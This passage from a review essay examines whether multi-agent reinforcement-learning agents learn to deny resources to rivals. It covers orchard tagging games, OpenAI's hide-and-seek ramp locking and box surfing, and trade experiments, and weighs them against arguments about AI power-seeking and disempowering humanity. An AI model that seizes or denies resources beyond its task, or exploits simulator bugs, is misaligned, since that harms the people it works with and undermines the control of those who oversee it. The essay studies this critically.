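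To test whether agents would learn to keep others out, Perolat and colleagues had to let only one of the twelve players use the beam. This suggests that equally armed players had not managed to hold territory on the open map. The player with the beam learned to stay in a small area and tag others to keep them out. It roamed less than the others and collected more apples. The other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the orchard, while the apple stock inside the territory generally stayed healthy.

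This matches the early arguments about instrumental goals more closely than anything in Gathering does. The lone tagger guards apples that it is not about to eat, because they will produce more apples later. The result also fits Bostrom's caveat that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile among agents of similar power, since the clear case of a territory on open ground came from a player whose rivals could not retaliate.

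People in similar laboratory games have also divided up the ground, though they did it by agreement. Janssen and Ostrom (2008), in *TURFS in the lab*, found that participants who could not communicate rapidly depleted the resource. Once they could talk face to face, they informally agreed to divide the space and harvest more slowly. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) let participants pay for a system of private property, and half of them did. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues see "hints of emergent institutions" in the commons game and related games, meaning systems of rules, norms or beliefs. The lone tagger's territory is a weak example at best, because the agent keeps it by using the beam.

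Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve players the beam again and used four new maps. Three had walled regions, and the fourth had the same layout without the interior walls. Regions with fewer entrances were easier to guard. To see whether an early lead lasted, they picked the player that had done best over the first 1,000 games and followed its rewards through the rest of training.

| Map | Inequality | What happened to the early leader |
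|---|---|---|
| One entrance per region, equal regions | Higher | Led for a while, then lost its lead |
| One entrance per region, one region with denser apples | Higher | Kept its lead |
| Three entrances per region, equal regions | Lower | Had no lasting advantage |
| No interior walls | Lower | Had no lasting advantage |

The three maps with equal regions have the same number of apples in the same places, so the differences in their results come from the walls. Walls make it easier to keep other agents out but don't change the reward function. Rewards were more unequal on the maps where keeping others out was easier. The reward-structure explanation would predict this, but inequality is only an indirect sign of denial, and Perolat and colleagues don't report how much tagging took place on each map.

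The results only partly support Omohundro's argument that getting to resources early brings a lasting advantage. On both single-entrance maps, the first player to learn to exclude others took most of the rewards for a long time. That lead lasted only on the map where one region was richer than the rest. Where the regions were equally good, the other players eventually caught up, presumably by learning to hold regions of their own.

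The link between exclusion and restraint also appears in later versions of the game. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) reports that agents that get inside a walled room can learn to shoot intruders in the corridor, and that they begin to harvest the room sustainably once they can defend it. Agapiou and colleagues likewise say that agents learn to harvest sustainably more easily after they have learned to keep others out.

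Selfish agents end up exhausting the orchard in the open version, whereas it recovered in the 2017 experiment. A change in the rules may explain the difference. In the 2022 version, an apple regrows in an empty spot with one apple nearby with a chance of 0.001 per step, a tenth of the original figure, and the highest possible chance is 0.025 instead of 0.1. Keeping some agents out may not be enough when apples regrow this slowly. The later researchers also used other learning algorithms, which matters if Caftory and colleagues are right about PPO.

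A third version gives each room two entrances, so defending it takes two players. Each has to trust the other to guard one door and not to eat too much. The designers had great difficulty training agents to do this. To produce reliable partners for their tests, they trained some agents with a penalty for crossing the middle of the room, which in effect gave each partner a private half to look after. The agents learned to hold a resource alone much more easily than together, even though cooperation would have benefited them.

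### When everyone else can tag

With twelve players, a two-by-two payoff table like those for Gathering can't cover every combination of taggers and non-taggers. Perolat and colleagues instead used a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. His *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) is about choices between two options where each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way. He opens with ice-hockey players who went without helmets, many of whom believed that wearing one would put them at a disadvantage. According to the news report he quotes, helmets would spread only through fear of injury or a rule requiring them.

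The horizontal axis of the diagram shows how many of the other players have chosen one of the two options, and two curves show the average payoff from each option. Comparing the curves shows which choice is better given what the others are doing. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) still uses these diagrams to check that newer versions of the orchard game are social dilemmas.

In the commons game, the two options are tagging and not tagging. After 3,000 games of training, the taggers' curve lies above the non-taggers' curve everywhere. Tagging is therefore dominant, meaning a player does better by tagging whatever the others do. So the only equilibrium, where nobody can gain by switching alone, has all twelve players tagging.

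Perolat and colleagues report that the group does best with seven non-taggers and five taggers. The reviewer thought that six non-taggers looked slightly better on the graph. Either mix does better than twelve taggers or twelve non-taggers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma versions of Gathering, both players would have done better if they had been peaceful. Here some tagging raises the average harvest, but every player still has a reason to tag after the group has enough taggers.

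The effect of one player's choice on the others also changes during training. After 500 games, when one more player switches from tagging to not tagging, all the others earn less. After 3,000 games, if more than five players are already non-taggers, the same switch helps the remaining taggers and hurts the other non-taggers. This is probably because skilled taggers can keep the new non-tagger off their ground, so it competes mainly with the players who can't defend themselves.

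Like the payoff matrices for Gathering, the diagram leaves out policies in between, such as firing only at visitors to one's own patch.

### Tagging among plentiful apples

The best evidence of a general habit in this game is that players first tagged rivals over the last few apples and later did so even when many were left, as if they had learned to remove rivals whatever the circumstances. In Gathering, by contrast, players did not learn to attack when apples were very plentiful.

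When apples are plentiful, a rival does more harm in this game than in Gathering. Well-stocked patches regrow fastest, and a visitor can quickly eat enough apples to make a patch regrow much more slowly. Tagging the rival can therefore increase the shooter's later reward, so the reward-structure explanation predicts some tagging even when apples are abundant.

There are at least two other possible causes. One is the threat of being tagged, as in MAgent's gathering game, which gives each player a stronger reason to strike first as more players tag. The other is crude generalization. A network that assigns tagging a high value when a rival and three apples are in view may also assign it a fairly high value when there are thirty apples. An experimenter could test this by moving trained players to an orchard where apples regrow at the same rate however many are eaten. If the players kept tagging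 there even though it lowered their own reward, the tagging would be a habit in the everyday sense. It would still be poor evidence for default convergence, which doesn't imply that agents continue denial after it stops being useful.

The players gave up tagging early in training, even though they had the beam and rivals to use it on, which is evidence against a built-in tendency towards denial. Someone who accepts default convergence can reply that the players took up tagging again once they were skilled enough to make apples scarce. This argument is stronger here than it was for Gathering, where the experimenters set the level of scarcity, because the players in the commons game created the shortage by getting better at the task they were trained for. If that is typical of capable agents that share a limited resource, denial can become worthwhile without anyone designing a shortage.

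The shortage also depended on how Perolat and colleagues designed the game. They built the large open map so that one agent could not remove all the apples but several together easily could. They also chose the number of players and gave them a beam that takes a competitor out of the orchard for 25 steps. Removing competitors in this way may matter a great deal. In a version of the game in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a hit only moves the victim to a random starting place, and it can resume picking immediately. Use of the beam fell towards zero under all but two of the algorithms tested, and the orchard lasted to the end of the game. But the training was meant to produce fair outcomes, so the weaker beam may not be the only reason that players stopped firing.

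## 2019: hide-and-seek players lock away ramps and boxes

In hide-and-seek, a seeker scores exactly when the hiders fail, so the two sides can't both do well by leaving each other alone, as players could in the apple games. Baker and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI added boxes and ramps to the game that carry no reward by themselves. After several hundred million games, the hiders had learned to lock down the ramps and every box they weren't using.

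### The rules of the game

Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers play in a simulated space with fixed walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider gets 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Every seeker gets the opposite. A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase in which the seekers can't move, nobody scores, and the hiders can run away or rearrange the objects.

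An agent can move, turn, grab an object in front of it and drag it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The reward function has no term for objects. Besides the reward for hiding or seeking, its only other term is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area.

Two of these rules make denial unusually easy. A lock holds without a guard, whereas the lone tagger in the orchard had to keep chasing visitors away. The designers also gave the hiders Omohundro's first-mover advantage through the preparation phase, which lets them reach every object first. The seekers can also lock objects, but only those the hiders have left free.

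The agents learned through self-play with PPO. Caftory and colleagues used the same algorithm in their orchard, where the players never recovered. The hide-and-seek agents had a discount factor of 0.998, which gave later rewards enough weight to make preparation worthwhile. At the start of a game, a point at the first scoring step was worth about 0.83 points, and a point at the last step about 0.62. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point at the first scoring step would have been worth about 0.00004, and the hiders would have had almost no reason to act before the seekers were free.

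### Six stages

Each team's new strategies created problems for the other, and this pressure moved both teams through six stages. Baker and colleagues plotted the average of three training runs.

| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Seekers chase, and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2. Forts | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
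| 3. Ramp use | Seekers bring ramps to the forts and climb in | About 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the unused boxes before building | Later still |

Once the seekers can chase well, running away stops working and a wall of boxes becomes valuable. The wall blocks the seekers' view for as long as it stands, and the hiders can build it before scoring starts. It has to shelter every hider, because the whole team loses its point if one of them is visible.

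When the hiders build a good fort, the seekers lose a point on almost every step, so they have much to gain from getting in. But a seeker's reward doesn't change until it has moved the ramp to the right place, climbed it and got over the wall, and the first few times it has to do all this by chance. That is probably why the seekers took another 75 million games to learn to use ramps. The hiders needed only about 10 million to respond, perhaps because they had already learned to drag and lock objects when building forts.

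Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage. But locking a ramp only fixes it in place and doesn't stop anyone from climbing it. The seekers learned to bring a box to the locked ramp, step across onto the box and ride it to the fort. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 paper that retells the case, treats this as a bug in the physics simulator. It quotes the original explanation that agents can apply a force to themselves whether or not they are on the ground. A seeker that grabs the box beneath it while pushing itself forward takes the box along. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes so that the seekers had none to ride.

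The order of events is evidence against a built-in urge to secure objects. For about 75 million games, the hiders had forts, a lock and ramps within reach, but ramp defence became a distinct stage only after the seekers had begun to climb. The hiders then did not defend spare boxes in a comparable way for about 270 million games, until surfing made the boxes dangerous. But default convergence requires only that agents take control of things when control helps them, and the hiders did so both times.

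### Why taking a tool counts as a gain

Suppose all the hiders are hidden for h of the 144 scoring steps. Each hider's total, ignoring the boundary penalty and discounting, is

h − (144 − h) = 2h − 144.

Each seeker's total is 144 − 2h. Anything that costs a seeker a certain number of points therefore gives each hider the same number.

In a made-up example, a fort keeps the hiders out of sight for the whole game if the seekers have no ramp. With a ramp, the seekers get in after 44 scoring steps and keep the hiders in view for the remaining 100. Locking the ramp raises a hider's total from −56 to 144, a gain of 200, and lowers a seeker's by the same amount. The hiders have no use for the ramp themselves, so they benefit only by keeping the seekers from using it.

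Locking the ramp during the preparation phase loses the hiders no points, but it takes time. If it leaves the fort unfinished for the first 10 scoring steps, the hiders lose 20 points and still come out 180 ahead. If the seekers haven't learned to climb, the hiders lose those 20 points for nothing. So even in a zero-sum game, denying a resource helps only when the opponent would have used it.

(The rewards of all the agents add up to zero only when the teams are the same size, and the boundary penalty can break the balance too. Neither matters much here, since the teams still want opposite things at every scoring step.)

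This makes hide-and-seek a weaker test of default convergence than its harmless-sounding goal suggests. In the apple games, removing a rival helps only if it leaves more for the attacker to eat, whereas a hider's reward is defined by the seekers' failure. Staying hidden and keeping the seekers' score as low as possible are the same goal in this game, so a hider has an obvious reason to take away the seekers' tools.

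A defender of default convergence can answer that many ordinary goals meet opposition. An agent has some reason to disarm an opponent that can undo its work, even if the agent's reward was never written as the opposite of anyone else's. That seems right, but the size of the incentive depends on how much the opponent can interfere and how hard it is to disarm. In hide-and-seek, the designers set both at levels that favour locking.

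### How robust the stages are

The hiders still kept the ramp from the seekers after at least one important change to the rules. Baker and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the game, called the quadrant, with a single room in one corner of the play area. In a variant where nobody could lock the ramp, the hiders dragged it into the room with them instead. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post about the work, also shows hiders exploiting the way objects collide in the simulator to remove ramps from the play area.

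In these variations, the hiders kept finding ways to put the ramp beyond the seekers' reach, so ramp defence is probably not just a by-product of the lock button. Both explanations would predict this, because ramps harm the hiders so much. In every version, though, the seekers still had an incentive to get in and could use a ramp to do so.

Other changes made a larger difference. Baker and colleagues normally varied the team sizes, objects and walls from game to game. When they removed the walls or reduced this variation, fewer stages appeared. Some hiders only learned to run away and hold boxes in front of themselves as movable shields, which doesn't deny the boxes to anyone in any interesting sense. An agent that meets much the same layout every time may find a simple routine that works well enough, so it never needs to learn to build forts.

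According to *AI Finds A Way*, early builds of the game had no boundary, so the hiders always won. A hider that can run away indefinitely doesn't need a fort, and a ramp poses no threat to it. The designers had to close off this easy win before more elaborate strategies could be useful.

Learning was also much slower when each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team. Baker and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the minimum number of long boxes, the most useful ones for building walls. A shared lock probably helps because any hider can release a box that a teammate has locked in the wrong place, whereas an individual lock can be released only by the hider that set it.

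Training results also depended on batch size. In the standard set-up, each policy update used a batch of 64,000 samples of experience, and the agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million games and 34 hours. With batches of 32,000, they needed only slightly more games. Baker and colleagues report that training never converged with batches of 16,000 or 8,000. OpenAI says more cautiously that these runs didn't reach ramp defence in the number of games allotted to them, so they may only have been slower.

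The rewards and rules were the same for every batch size, so the incentive to deny resources didn't by itself determine whether the agents learned to do so. The same was true across the different algorithms in the orchard.

### Later replications

Other researchers have reproduced the central result, though not all of them were entirely independent of the original team. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, built a system for large-scale training and tested it on hide-and-seek. They reproduced the original solution up to five times faster and solved a harder variant with more than 15,000 processor cores. The stages they list end with ramp defence. Yi Wu, a co-author of *SRL*, had also worked on the 2019 paper. The replication is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's private training software, but it provides little evidence about other games.

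*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes a quadrant game with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. All the agents can see everything. Four stages appeared again, ending in ramp defence, where the hiders either moved the ramp into their room or pushed it far from the wall and locked it. Denial can therefore emerge even in a very small version of the game, provided it includes a ramp that would help the seeker.

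Agents learn this less easily on a larger map. *AutoDIME* (2022), a study of how to generate useful training environments automatically, enlarged the quadrant from 6 to 9 metres to make the skills harder to discover. According to the paper, a seeker first has to use a ramp successfully by accident, or a hider has to move one out of reach by accident, and such accidents are rarer in a larger space. This fits the long delays between the 2019 stages. The agents had to stumble on arrangements that changed their reward, because they didn't work out from a ramp's shape that it could be a danger.

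Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, changed the game more radically. Their agents fly like drones and would have had no use for ramps, so the game had none. Hiders could block doors and windows with movable props. The seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to build shelters. No contest over ramps developed, as the reward-structure explanation predicts, but none could have developed without ramps in the game.

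The study is otherwise poor evidence about unrewarded behaviour. Kamal and colleagues gave hiders a reward for closing a door or window, so building was rewarded directly. They also trained the hiders on increasingly difficult levels. A comparison group that started on the hardest level learned only to run away in 3.3 million training steps.

Kamal and colleagues report that their hiders learned to build shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with about 25 million in the OpenAI experiment, and present this as a large gain in efficiency. The 2019 paper's figure, however, counts games rather than steps, and 25 million games of 240 steps each come to about 6 billion steps. The flying hiders learned quickly, but the extra reward, easier levels and different world make it impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the method.

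The most recent version of the experiment, *AgentGarten* (2026), uses pretrained foundation models as agents. They see the scene as first-person images, act by writing short Python programs, and record what they learn in a playbook of skill files that they take into the next round. They reach multi-step tool use quickly, whereas the 2019 agents started from random networks and needed a long random search. This version is less useful than the original as evidence of what rewards alone produce, because the models' web training text probably covers forts, hide-and-seek and perhaps the OpenAI experiment itself. An agent that locks a ramp might be drawing more on that text than on anything it discovered in the game.

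These replications show that the result is repeatable and that it changes with the agents' environment. They don't test whether agents with other goals would behave the same way, because none of them gives the agents a reason to leave the other side's tools alone or a goal unrelated to an opponent.

### Food inside the fort

In an appendix, Baker and colleagues report trying some other objectives, which come closer to the earlier contests over food. In one variant, hiders could also earn reward by eating food placed in the play area. They learned to build their forts around the food, but when it was spread too widely, they ignored it and went on hiding.

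The incentives explain both results. A hider that leaves the fort to eat puts its whole team's score at risk, so food inside the walls is worth much more than food outside. The available boxes can enclose only a limited area. When the food is too scattered to fit inside, hiders have to go where the seekers can see them to reach it, and the reward for eating may no longer outweigh the loss.

The hiders would have built a fort anyway. Building it around the food lets the same walls serve two purposes, and doesn't show that the hiders were trying to keep the food from anyone. Their response to widely scattered food is more informative. Agents with a strong general tendency to gather resources might have made some effort to collect it, but these agents left it alone when the drawbacks outweighed the reward. Bostrom allowed for this case when he wrote that acquiring more may often not be worth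 the trouble.

In the second variant, the hiders had to protect food. They learned to trap the seekers in a corner with boxes instead of walling off the food the way they had walled off themselves. This is efficient if the seekers stand still while the hiders prepare, because a few boxes around the seekers can protect food anywhere on the map.

Denial is the assigned goal here and needs no explanation, but the hiders' method is notable. A designer who asked for the food to be kept safe might have pictured guards or a fence around it, but the hiders confined the seekers instead. Omohundro's argument gives reason to expect this kind of substitution from a system whose goals don't include other agents' freedom. The reward structure can also explain it, since confining the seekers worked and carried no penalty.

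### Did the hiders learn a general habit?

If hide-and-seek had taught the agents to gather and secure objects whatever the task, they would probably show some sign of it on new tasks. Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five tasks without an opponent. For comparison, they also trained agents from scratch and agents that had first learned to explore.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Hide-and-seek agents compared with the others |
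|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch objects move out of view and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting place | Slightly better |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better |
| Construction from a blueprint | Move boxes onto marked places | Slightly better |
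| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward, but slightly slower |

The shelter result is the most surprising of the five because the agents had spent much of their training building shelters, yet this didn't help them build one around a cylinder. OpenAI concludes that the agents had the skill to move objects precisely but couldn't use it in other contexts after only a little further training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the gains on three tasks came from reusing what the network had learned about perceiving objects, and that it would have had to reuse whole skills to do better on the others.

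The hiders seem to have learned to lock ramps in hide-and-seek, rather than to lock objects in general. A network with a strong general habit of securing objects should have found the two locking tasks very easy, but the hide-and-seek network had only a small advantage on them. Even that advantage is not clear evidence of a habit, because the tasks reward locking and an agent could benefit simply from recognising boxes more quickly.

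But these tests were designed to measure skill, and they can't establish whether the agents tended to deny resources to rivals. None of the five tasks includes a rival, and the extra training could have erased a habit before it showed up in the scores. A better experiment would put trained hiders, with no further training, into a world where the seekers can't climb, and count how many ramps they still lock. If they kept locking ramps to their own disadvantage, that would be a habit, similar to that of the agent Thorstad describes, which kept collecting keys it no longer needed. If they stopped, that would suggest that they respond to what the seekers can do.

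Poor transfer also weakens the case for default convergence less than it may appear to. The claim is about what agents trained for different goals each come to do, so it would hold even if every agent had to learn denial from scratch. These results should somewhat reassure someone who fears that AI systems will carry a tendency to acquire things from one job to the next, but they are less reassuring to anyone who expects each new job to supply its own reasons for doing so.

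The exploring agents provide a rough test of a different goal. OpenAI rewarded them for reaching arrangements they had rarely visited, in one version counting only the positions of the boxes. The agents moved boxes around without obvious direction and built nothing resembling a shelter. OpenAI uses the contrast to argue that competition produces skills that are more recognisably human. It is a weak test of denial, since an agent looking for new arrangements of boxes has reason to keep them loose, and both explanations predict that it locks very little.

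### How writers on AI risk have used the case

In its post, OpenAI presented the experiment as a way to get agents to teach themselves complicated skills, and suggested that agents adapting to one another "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior". It stressed that the designers gave the agents no direct incentive to touch objects, but it didn't describe the locked ramps as a grab for power or a warning about future systems.

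*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites hide-and-seek in its discussion of power-seeking, as evidence that trained agents already develop instrumental goals such as using tools. This limited claim is correct, because the agents learned to control the boxes and ramps as a means of winning.

Hide-and-seek shows that agents can learn to control an object when controlling it helps enough and training is long enough. A bolder argument is that the boxes and ramps are small-scale versions of money, computing power or political influence. The agents took control of whatever mattered to their reward, so a much more capable system should be expected to do the same with whatever matters to its goals in the real world. This argument also requires that control would help with most goals, which needs separate evidence because Baker and colleagues chose one goal and built a world in which winning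 depends on the objects.

The hiders also learned differently from the kind of agent the argument describes. Omohundro's chess robot decides to rob banks by reasoning, whereas the hiders needed roughly 10 million games, or about 2.4 billion steps, to develop ramp defence after the seekers began to climb. The 2019 results don't show whether a trained hider foresees the seeker on the ramp or has only become very likely to drag ramps away when it sees them. If future systems can plan, they might reach the same result without the long training, which is a reason for concern, but the experiment didn't demonstrate this.

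Thorstad disputes the inference that many agents would pursue something because it would help with many goals. He adds that the argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue such things far enough to disempower humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

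Apart from the boundary penalty, the hiders' reward function contained only the hiding score, so nothing in it discouraged them from taking the seekers' tools. The case therefore shows agents pursuing useful things in the setting where this behavior arises most easily, when they have a single goal. It provides almost no evidence about whether agents would go as far as disempowering anyone, because a hider can lock only a handful of objects on one small map, and the environment resets after 240 steps.

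The experiment gives writers on AI risk firmer support for a narrower point, that designers can fail to predict which objects agents will find worth taking. Baker and colleagues wrote the rules and knew every object in the world, yet they expected the contest to end with the ramps. Seekers then learned box surfing, which let them attack using boxes provided for building forts, and the hiders responded by locking all the spare boxes. Even if the reward structure explains this behavior, the designers' oversight would still matter to anyone trying to prevent denial by deciding in advance which objects are worth taking, because it happened in a world far simpler than the real one.

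## 2018 to 2023: what happens when the rewards or the available actions change

Between 2018 and 2023, several groups trained similar agents in similar worlds but changed what earned reward, what the agents could do, or whom they met. When a hit no longer removed a rival from the map, selfish agents learned to stop shooting one another but kept over-harvesting. In worlds without weapons, agents learned to trade, and a few learned to interfere with other agents' trades.

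### A beam that fines its target

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used two five-player games. Harvest is a version of the 2017 orchard with different regrowth rates. An apple grows back with a probability of 0.005 per step if one other apple is nearby, 0.02 if two are, and 0.05 if three or more are.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while a nearby river is fairly clean. Waste keeps building up in the river, and each game starts with too much of it for any apples to grow. A player who leaves the field to clean the river earns nothing for it, while those who stay eat the apples that grow as a result.

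In both games, a player hit by the beam loses 50 points instead of being removed. The shooter loses 1 point for a hit and nothing for a miss.

A fined player can keep picking, so a selfish player, whose reward is only its own points, gains from a hit only if the victim changes its behaviour. Even then, the shooter gives up points to impose the fine, while all the other players share the benefit without giving up any, so punishing over-harvesters is itself a social dilemma.

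McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained selfish agents in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest with separate patches of apples. At first the agents fired so often that their scores were negative. They soon learned to stop and their scores rose, but they couldn't reliably keep the patches alive and failed to keep the river clean.

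McKee and colleagues do not report a second wave of shooting like the one that occurred when resources became scarce in the 2017 experiment. This suggests that the earlier players fired because a hit removed a competitor. But the comparison is rough because the later experiment also had fewer players, a different learning algorithm and different regrowth rules. A cleaner test would replace removal with a fine and change nothing else.

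### Disliking being behind and disliking being ahead

Hughes and colleagues wanted agents that would cooperate in these games, so they changed the reward. They borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games turn down unfair gains and punish cheats. If rᵢ is player i's own reward and N is the number of players, the player's new reward is

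Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The α term penalizes a player for having less than others, and the β term penalizes it for having more. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt, respectively. Players rarely eat at the same moment, so the comparison between players uses a running total in which older rewards count for progressively less. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

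The envy term gives a player a reason to fire. Suppose a player has recently eaten 10 fewer apples than one rival and the same number as the other three players. With α = 5, the gap reduces its reward by 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 points. If it fines the rival, it loses 1 point and falls 1 behind the other three, which takes away another 3.75. But the rival's running total drops by 50, so the 12.5-point penalty disappears. The player ends up 7.75 points better off on that step without having gained an apple.

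Hughes and colleagues trained groups with each term and compared them with ordinary selfish agents, which did badly in both games.

| Added term | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Envy | Large improvement, even with one envious agent out of five | No improvement |
| Guilt | Small improvement with all five agents guilty | Large improvement, with two of the five doing most of the cleaning |

In Harvest, a player that strips a patch immediately pulls ahead of the others, so envious agents fine it at about the time it does the damage. This timing matters, because effective policing no longer emerged when Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy penalty. The group also lost a large part of its gains to fines.

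In Cleanup, a guilty player can quickly reduce its own penalty by cleaning, because that grows apples for the others to eat, but fining an idle player doesn't make cleaning any more attractive. Hughes and colleagues note that guilty agents are easy to exploit and that guilt works only if most of the group has it.

Envious agents punish whoever is ahead, and in Harvest that is usually an over-harvester. Another experiment separates being ahead from over-harvesting. Two players sit in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer player has a button that removes all of the richer player's remaining apples. Unlike selfish agents, envious agents pressed the button, even though it brought them no apples and the richer player had done nothing to them.

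This follows from the formula. If the rooms hold 10 and 20 apples and α is 5, the poorer player's reward is 10 − 5 × 10 = −40 if it leaves its neighbour alone, and 10 if it presses the button before the neighbour has eaten anything. This is pure denial, since the agent destroys a resource that it could never have used. The reward function comes close to rewarding denial directly, so the result is poor evidence for default convergence. But it does show that a change meant to produce cooperation in one game can produce destruction in another.

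### Different degrees of concern for others

McKee and colleagues used a measure from social psychology called Social Value Orientation. It expresses the division of reward as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five for each game. They described the split of points between an agent and the others as an angle, θ. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90° the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle and a reward of r − w · |target − θ|, where r is its own points and w sets how much the target matters. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average.

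| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° (equal shares) | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Varied, averaging 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

In HarvestPatch, agents rewarded for equal shares harvested only about 13 per cent more than selfish ones. Their target angle depends on how reward is divided, not on the total, so five agents that deplete the apples at the same rate can all meet it. Rewarding equal shares therefore doesn't by itself give agents an incentive to conserve apples.

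The altruists collected a high total but divided it very unequally. Most of them held back, and a few specialized in eating what the others left. Populations with varied targets shared the harvest much more evenly. In one such HarvestPatch population, the agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. They spread out over the orchard without any agent driving them apart, whereas the tagger of 2017 had held its territory by force.

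McKee and colleagues tested only targets between 0° and 90°. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) also describes a competitive orientation, in which a person tries to maximize the difference between their own outcome and other people's. An agent with that preference would have a reason to deny others apples even if the apples never ran out, because it would gain from their losses, as the hiders did from the seekers' losses in hide-and-seek.

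### Trade in a world without weapons

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agents no way to attack. Their game, Fruit Market, has five apple farmers and five banana farmers. A farmer at a ripe tree of its own kind always gets two pieces of fruit, but at the other kind of tree it has only a 5 per cent chance per step of getting fruit. Harvesting earns no reward, but eating earns 1 point for the fruit a farmer harvests easily and 8 for the other kind.

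Players trade by choosing from a list of offers, such as two apples for one banana. When two nearby players make compatible offers, the game swaps the fruit in a single step, so neither can take the other's fruit without giving up their own. Players gain from trading at every exchange rate on the list. Even at three apples for one banana, an apple farmer exchanges apples worth 3 points for a banana worth 8.

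The agents learned to specialize and trade, and apples became cheaper when Johanson and colleagues doubled the number of apple trees. But the agents discovered trade only under fairly narrow conditions:

- **Hunger.** A player normally loses 1 point per step once it has gone 30 steps without eating. Trained agents almost never let this happen, yet when Johanson and colleagues removed the penalty, virtually no trade developed. Agents mostly harvested the fruit they preferred to eat and carried less than one piece of each kind on average, so they had little to offer. Trade returned, more slowly, when farmers without the hunger penalty could harvest only their own kind of fruit.
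- **Simpler actions.** When players could only drop fruit or hand it to a neighbour, they soon stopped using these actions altogether.
- **The learning algorithm.** An older algorithm, A2C, produced no trade, and about half of its agents never learned even to feed themselves properly.

Agents can fail to discover an arrangement, whether peaceful or hostile, even when it would benefit all of them. This is one reason not to treat the lack of cooperation in the apple games as a sign that agents prefer conflict.

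Fruit Market also has the clearest instrumental acquisition of any game so far. In Gathering, picking up an apple earned a reward directly. In Fruit Market, an apple farmer on one map harvested about 194 apples per game, ate 3 and sold 187. It gathered apples to trade them, much as Omohundro's chess robot would gather money. On a map with little fruit in the middle, some agents became merchants. One banana farmer bought about 208 apples per game, ate 177 and resold 30 to players elsewhere.

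None of the agents stockpiled fruit. On the maps for which Johanson and colleagues list totals, agents typically finished with one to four pieces of each fruit. They had no reason to keep more, since one piece is enough to reset a player's hunger and leftovers are worthless when the game ends. The rules made robbery impossible, so the lack of fighting does not show that agents would rather trade than rob if they had the choice.

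### Giving food away to be left in peace

*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes an environment where agents can steal but still have no weapon. Four agents gather fruit on one side of a small map and greens on the other. They can pick food up and put it down half a unit at a time. At each step, an agent automatically eats a tenth of a unit of whatever it carries, earning 1 point if it has both foods and 0.1 if it has only one. It also earns points for picking up newly grown food.

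Darkness makes trade worthwhile. Agents lose up to 10 points per step in the dark unless they stand near a campfire in the middle of the map, so each agent has time to visit only one kind of food patch before nightfall. It then spends the night beside others that may have the food it lacks. After about 55,000 rounds of training, pairs of agents began to swap food by each putting down half a unit and then changing places. The four agents eventually exchanged about nine units of fruit and nine of greens over three nights.

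With a maximum penalty of 3 points, agents stayed out later to collect both foods for themselves and traded much less. With no penalty, they sometimes dropped food but rarely got any in return. As in Fruit Market, harsher conditions produced more trade because they discouraged self-sufficiency and kept possible partners together.

In one of the five standard runs, an agent with plenty of greens put some down away from the fire, and a second agent went to collect them. While the second agent was away, the first traded with a third. Garbus and Pollack then took control of the first agent and withheld the greens. The second agent responded by standing where the traders needed to put their food, and at one point it was in position to take a piece of fruit before the intended partner could.

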